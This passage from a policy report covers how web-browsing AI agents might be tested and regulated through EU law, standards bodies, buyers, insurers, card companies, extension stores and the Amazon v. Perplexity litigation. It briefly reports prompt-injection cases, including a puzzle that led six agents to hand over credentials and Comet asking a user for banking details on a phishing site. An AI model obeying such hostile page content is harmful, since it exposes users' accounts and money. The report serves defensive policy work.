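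The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, may matter more for web agents. It applies whether or not a product's use is high-risk, and it lists browsers as "important products". A browser maker can assess its own product if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessment. How far the Act applies to an agent depends on how the developer packages it.

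- A browser with a built-in agent, such as Comet, falls in the important category.
- An extension such as Claude in Chrome is software too, but it probably belongs in the default category, where its maker can assess it without outside help.
- A desktop chat app with a browser inside it does not become an important product merely because it contains one.
- A remote browser that people reach through a website may fall outside the Act, unless it supports a function of an app or device that the company also sells.

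This sorting does not match the danger very well. An extension running in the user's signed-in browser can reach more accounts than a new browser with no cookies, but it may get the lighter assessment.

From December 11, 2027, products under the Act must be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and makers must fix new ones without delay. It is unclear how this applies to prompt injection. Treating the general weakness as a known vulnerability would keep every current web agent off the market, because developers admit that they can't remove it, but excluding prompt injection entirely would leave the most distinctive danger of these products uncovered. A workable reading is that a specific, repeatable attack counts as a known vulnerability, while the general weakness belongs in the risk assessment that the Act also requires. Under that reading, BioShocking, the puzzle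 that led six agents to hand over credentials, would count, and a company that closed the report without acting would be breaking the law.

One duty, in force since September 11, 2026, requires makers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger this duty, so it would not have required anyone to report BioShocking.

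Liability law adds some pressure after harm has occurred. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and EU countries have to apply it to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not for purely financial loss. A user may therefore have a claim under the directive if an agent deletes family photographs, but will have to rely on other law if it buys the wrong ticket.

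### What the standards bodies offer

Several international and industry bodies have also published documents that developers of web agents could follow. The table shows what each document would contribute to a test.

| Body | Publication | Status | A test that an agent could fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how an organisation manages AI | Voluntary, with certification available | No. Auditors examine the organisation's procedures. |
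| ETSI, a European standards body | TS 104 223 (2025), baseline security requirements for AI | Voluntary | In part. It calls for security testing before release but sets no attacks or pass mark. |
| W3C, which develops web standards | WebMCP, a community draft for websites that offer functions directly to agents | A proposal, not a W3C standard | No |
| IETF, which develops internet protocols | Drafts on cryptographic signatures for automated visitors | Work in progress | Only of identity. A hijacked agent can still have a valid signature. |
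| OWASP, a software security charity | *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), with goal hijacking listed first | Advice | No. It is a list of risks. |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) | Voluntary | No. It recommends testing but sets no pass mark. |

*Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026), from the IT auditors' association ISACA, adds a set of controls and a checklist of secure default settings. Checklists like this help inspectors because many items have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the agent starts with access to saved passwords, but they can't show how often an agent follows instructions on a malicious page.

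The documents are general so that they can apply to agents that write code, answer customers or operate machinery. Web agents need narrower requirements that name browser modes and particular attacks. The harmonised browser standard that ETSI has been drafting under the Cyber Resilience Act is probably the best existing place for them. For example, a rule that the harness must not type text from one site into another without the user's approval fits better in a browser standard than in one on managing AI.

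### Buyers, insurers and card companies

Nobody needs a new law to refuse to buy an untested agent. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, points out that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence purchasing requirements and what supervisors expect of regulated companies such as banks. A bank that wants an agent for 5,000 employees could write four conditions into the contract:

1. The supplier provides results for the exact model, harness and browser mode that the bank will use.
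2. The supplier repeats the tests after every change of model, before the new version reaches employees.
3. The bank may hire its own attackers to test the agent on fictional accounts.
4. The bank may suspend payments if a serious attack remains unfixed after 14 days.

Buyers can require testing as soon as they sign a contract, and they have no reason to overstate how well the product performs. This works poorly for small companies, which usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, and not at all for individual subscribers. Consumers could still benefit if suppliers found it cheaper to sell everyone the version they had tested for a large customer, such as a bank.

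Private certification could spread the cost of testing among many buyers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence about any particular agent. AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is more useful because it covers agents and calls for repeated technical tests while the certificate is valid. Its weakness, as with paid grading of benchmarks, is that the developer chooses and pays the examiner. Publishing the failed tests along with the certificate would make it harder for an examiner to be lenient.

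The same company helps arrange insurance for agents, which gives insurers a financial interest in accurate tests. In the earlier example of 50 hijackings a day at £200 each, an insurer covering those losses would expect to pay £3.65 million a year and would have to charge more than that. A developer who halved the attack success rate would cut expected claims by about £1.8 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of testing.

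This calculation is difficult for insurers because they have few past claims from which to estimate either number, and the losses may all occur at once. Insurers often exclude such risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion can push a business customer to demand evidence from the developer, because the business would bear the loss, but it doesn't require testing.

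Card companies may have more power than any other private group to require testing of agents that make payments. They already require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard, PCI DSS, which includes penetration tests (attempts by hired experts to break in) at least once a year and after significant changes. They enforce this through contracts with banks and merchants. They could set similar conditions for agents that make payments, and a developer whose agent failed to meet them would lose the ability to pay by card. These conditions would not address harms that involve no payment, such as stolen emails.

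Extension stores can act even faster. Google's Chrome Web Store already requires extensions to request the narrowest permissions they need, and Google can remove one that breaks the rules. It could also require hijacking tests for any extension that operates other websites. But Google sells its own agent, auto browse, which would not pass through the store, so Google would be judging only competitors such as Claude in Chrome. Rivals would reasonably ask for an outside laboratory to run the tests. Stores also cannot set rules for a browser that people download directly from its maker, or for an agent on a remote server.

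### Websites that refuse agents

A website could require proof of testing before it lets an agent in. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the most important American case on web agents so far, is about whether a website can enforce its refusal to admit an agent.

Amazon (2025) raised safety concerns in the letter that preceded the lawsuit, citing press reports of security tests in which Comet visited a phishing site and asked its user for banking details. Amazon had also repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify Comet's agent to the store. Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

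Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that customers' permission did not change this, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

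On August 4, the appeals court overturned the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning, which depends on how Comet works.

1. Comet runs on the user's computer, and only the browser communicates with Amazon's servers.
2. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions about what to do on the page.
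3. Perplexity's own computers therefore never connect to Amazon's, so Perplexity does not "access" them in the sense of the law.
4. The agent can't be the one gaining access either, because the law concerns access by a person. The person is the user, who has an account.

The judges added that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping with the supposed intrusion. They also stressed that they were not creating a legal regime for agents and had not ruled out other claims.

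The decision gives developers a legal reason to run agents in the user's own browser rather than a remote one. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. A remote browser makes that kind of connection, so its developer can rely less on the ruling than Perplexity can. But an agent in the user's own browser can usually reach more of the user's accounts, which can make it more dangerous for the user.

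Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against "rogue actions" by agents and are in the best position to do so, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had begun blocking Muse, a Meta agent, the evening before. Muse users who tried to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had accepted as customers. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said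 that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

The August ruling therefore limits one legal option for websites, but they can still block agents technically and may be able to enforce their terms through contract law. However, a website's interests differ from its customers'. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which has nothing to do with whether an agent is safe. A shop that wants people to believe it excludes agents for safety reasons should publish its test, admit any agent that passes, and apply the same test to its own agents.

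### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines | Months to years | High, with a small budget | Nothing to sell, but open to political pressure | None directly |
| EU law and its standards | Years | Wide, though companies supply many of the experts | Public authorities decide, but makers can often assess themselves | Fines and removal from the market |
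| Large buyers | Months | Varies greatly | High | Loss of a contract |
| Private certification | Months | Potentially high | The developer pays | Loss of a certificate |
| Insurance | Months, once claims data exist | Strong on losses, new to agents | The insurer's own money is at stake | Higher premiums or no cover |
| Card companies | Months to years | Strong on fraud | They earn fees from payments | Loss of card payments |
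| Extension stores | Days to weeks | Strong on browser permissions | The store's owner may sell a rival agent | Removal from the store |
| Websites | Hours | Detailed knowledge of their own site only | The owner may want to keep agents out | Blocking and lawsuits |

Few of the bodies that could require testing are both fast and independent. A store or website can block an agent within days, but its owner may gain from doing so. Although the EU can fine unwilling companies, its high-risk duties will take effect years after the products arrive. Large buyers combine speed and independence best, so they are the most realistic source of a requirement in 2027, but most lack the skill to design the tests. They would be far more effective if a public body published a procedure that they could copy into contracts.

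CAISI would be a natural choice to write the test procedure if it resumed publishing. If it does not, buyers could jointly fund an independent laboratory to do so, or a standards body could take on the work. Legislators could later cite the procedure, after buyers had found its worst faults.

### Whether it is too early for a standard

A committee that set a standard today could easily choose a weak test. If it had adopted AgentDojo's published attacks in 2024, it might have approved the agent that CAISI later hijacked most of the time with new attacks. Developers would then have trained their models against the listed attacks, and scores would have improved much faster than the products' security. Revising a formal standard commonly takes years, so buyers might have trusted those scores long after attackers had switched to other methods.

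Standards can also favour large companies. Suppose a proper attack test takes experts 400 hours at £150 an hour, or £60,000, and a developer has to repeat it for each of four model changes a year. The £240,000 bill would hardly matter to Google but could put a company with three employees out of business. Large companies can also afford to send people to committee meetings, where they may argue for rules that suit their designs. A rule requiring the agent's developer to control the whole browser, for instance, might improve security but would exclude every company that sells an extension.

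The best reply to the first objection is that a standard can set the testing procedure while a laboratory keeps updating the attacks. PCI DSS similarly requires regular penetration tests without listing every attack testers should try. For web agents, the work could be divided as follows.

| Fixed in the standard | Renewed every few months |
|---|---|
| What the attacker controls and knows | The wording and placement of hostile text |
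| Hours of expert effort and attempts per scenario | Attacks developed against the current version |
| How to score attacks, ordinary tasks and false alarms | User tasks and copied sites |
| Which orders the harness must refuse, even if an attacker controls the model | New routes by which an attacker might give those orders |
| What the developer must publish | The secret tasks and their answers |

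The last column makes it much harder to train for the test. It also costs money every quarter, and the laboratory would have to retest a few older agents on each new set to keep the scores comparable.

The committee can address cost by tying the amount of testing to what an agent can access and how many tasks it does a day. A small developer could then start with a smaller test and pay for more as its revenue grew. Large companies would still have an advantage, because finding a good attack takes about as much skill for a small product as for a large one. A shared laboratory that charged according to revenue would help, if the large companies agreed to pay more than their own tests cost.

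Delaying a standard also has a drawback, because buyers can't properly compare developers' attack success rates until a common procedure exists. A first standard could specify how to report the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards. It wouldn't need to set a pass mark.

The more serious risk for a renewable standard is that the renewal stops. A laboratory can lose its funding or its director, as CAISSI's recent history shows, and developers would then keep passing a test that everybody has learned. Certificates should therefore expire if the laboratory has not replaced the attacks within six months. This would give developers a reason to help keep the laboratory running.
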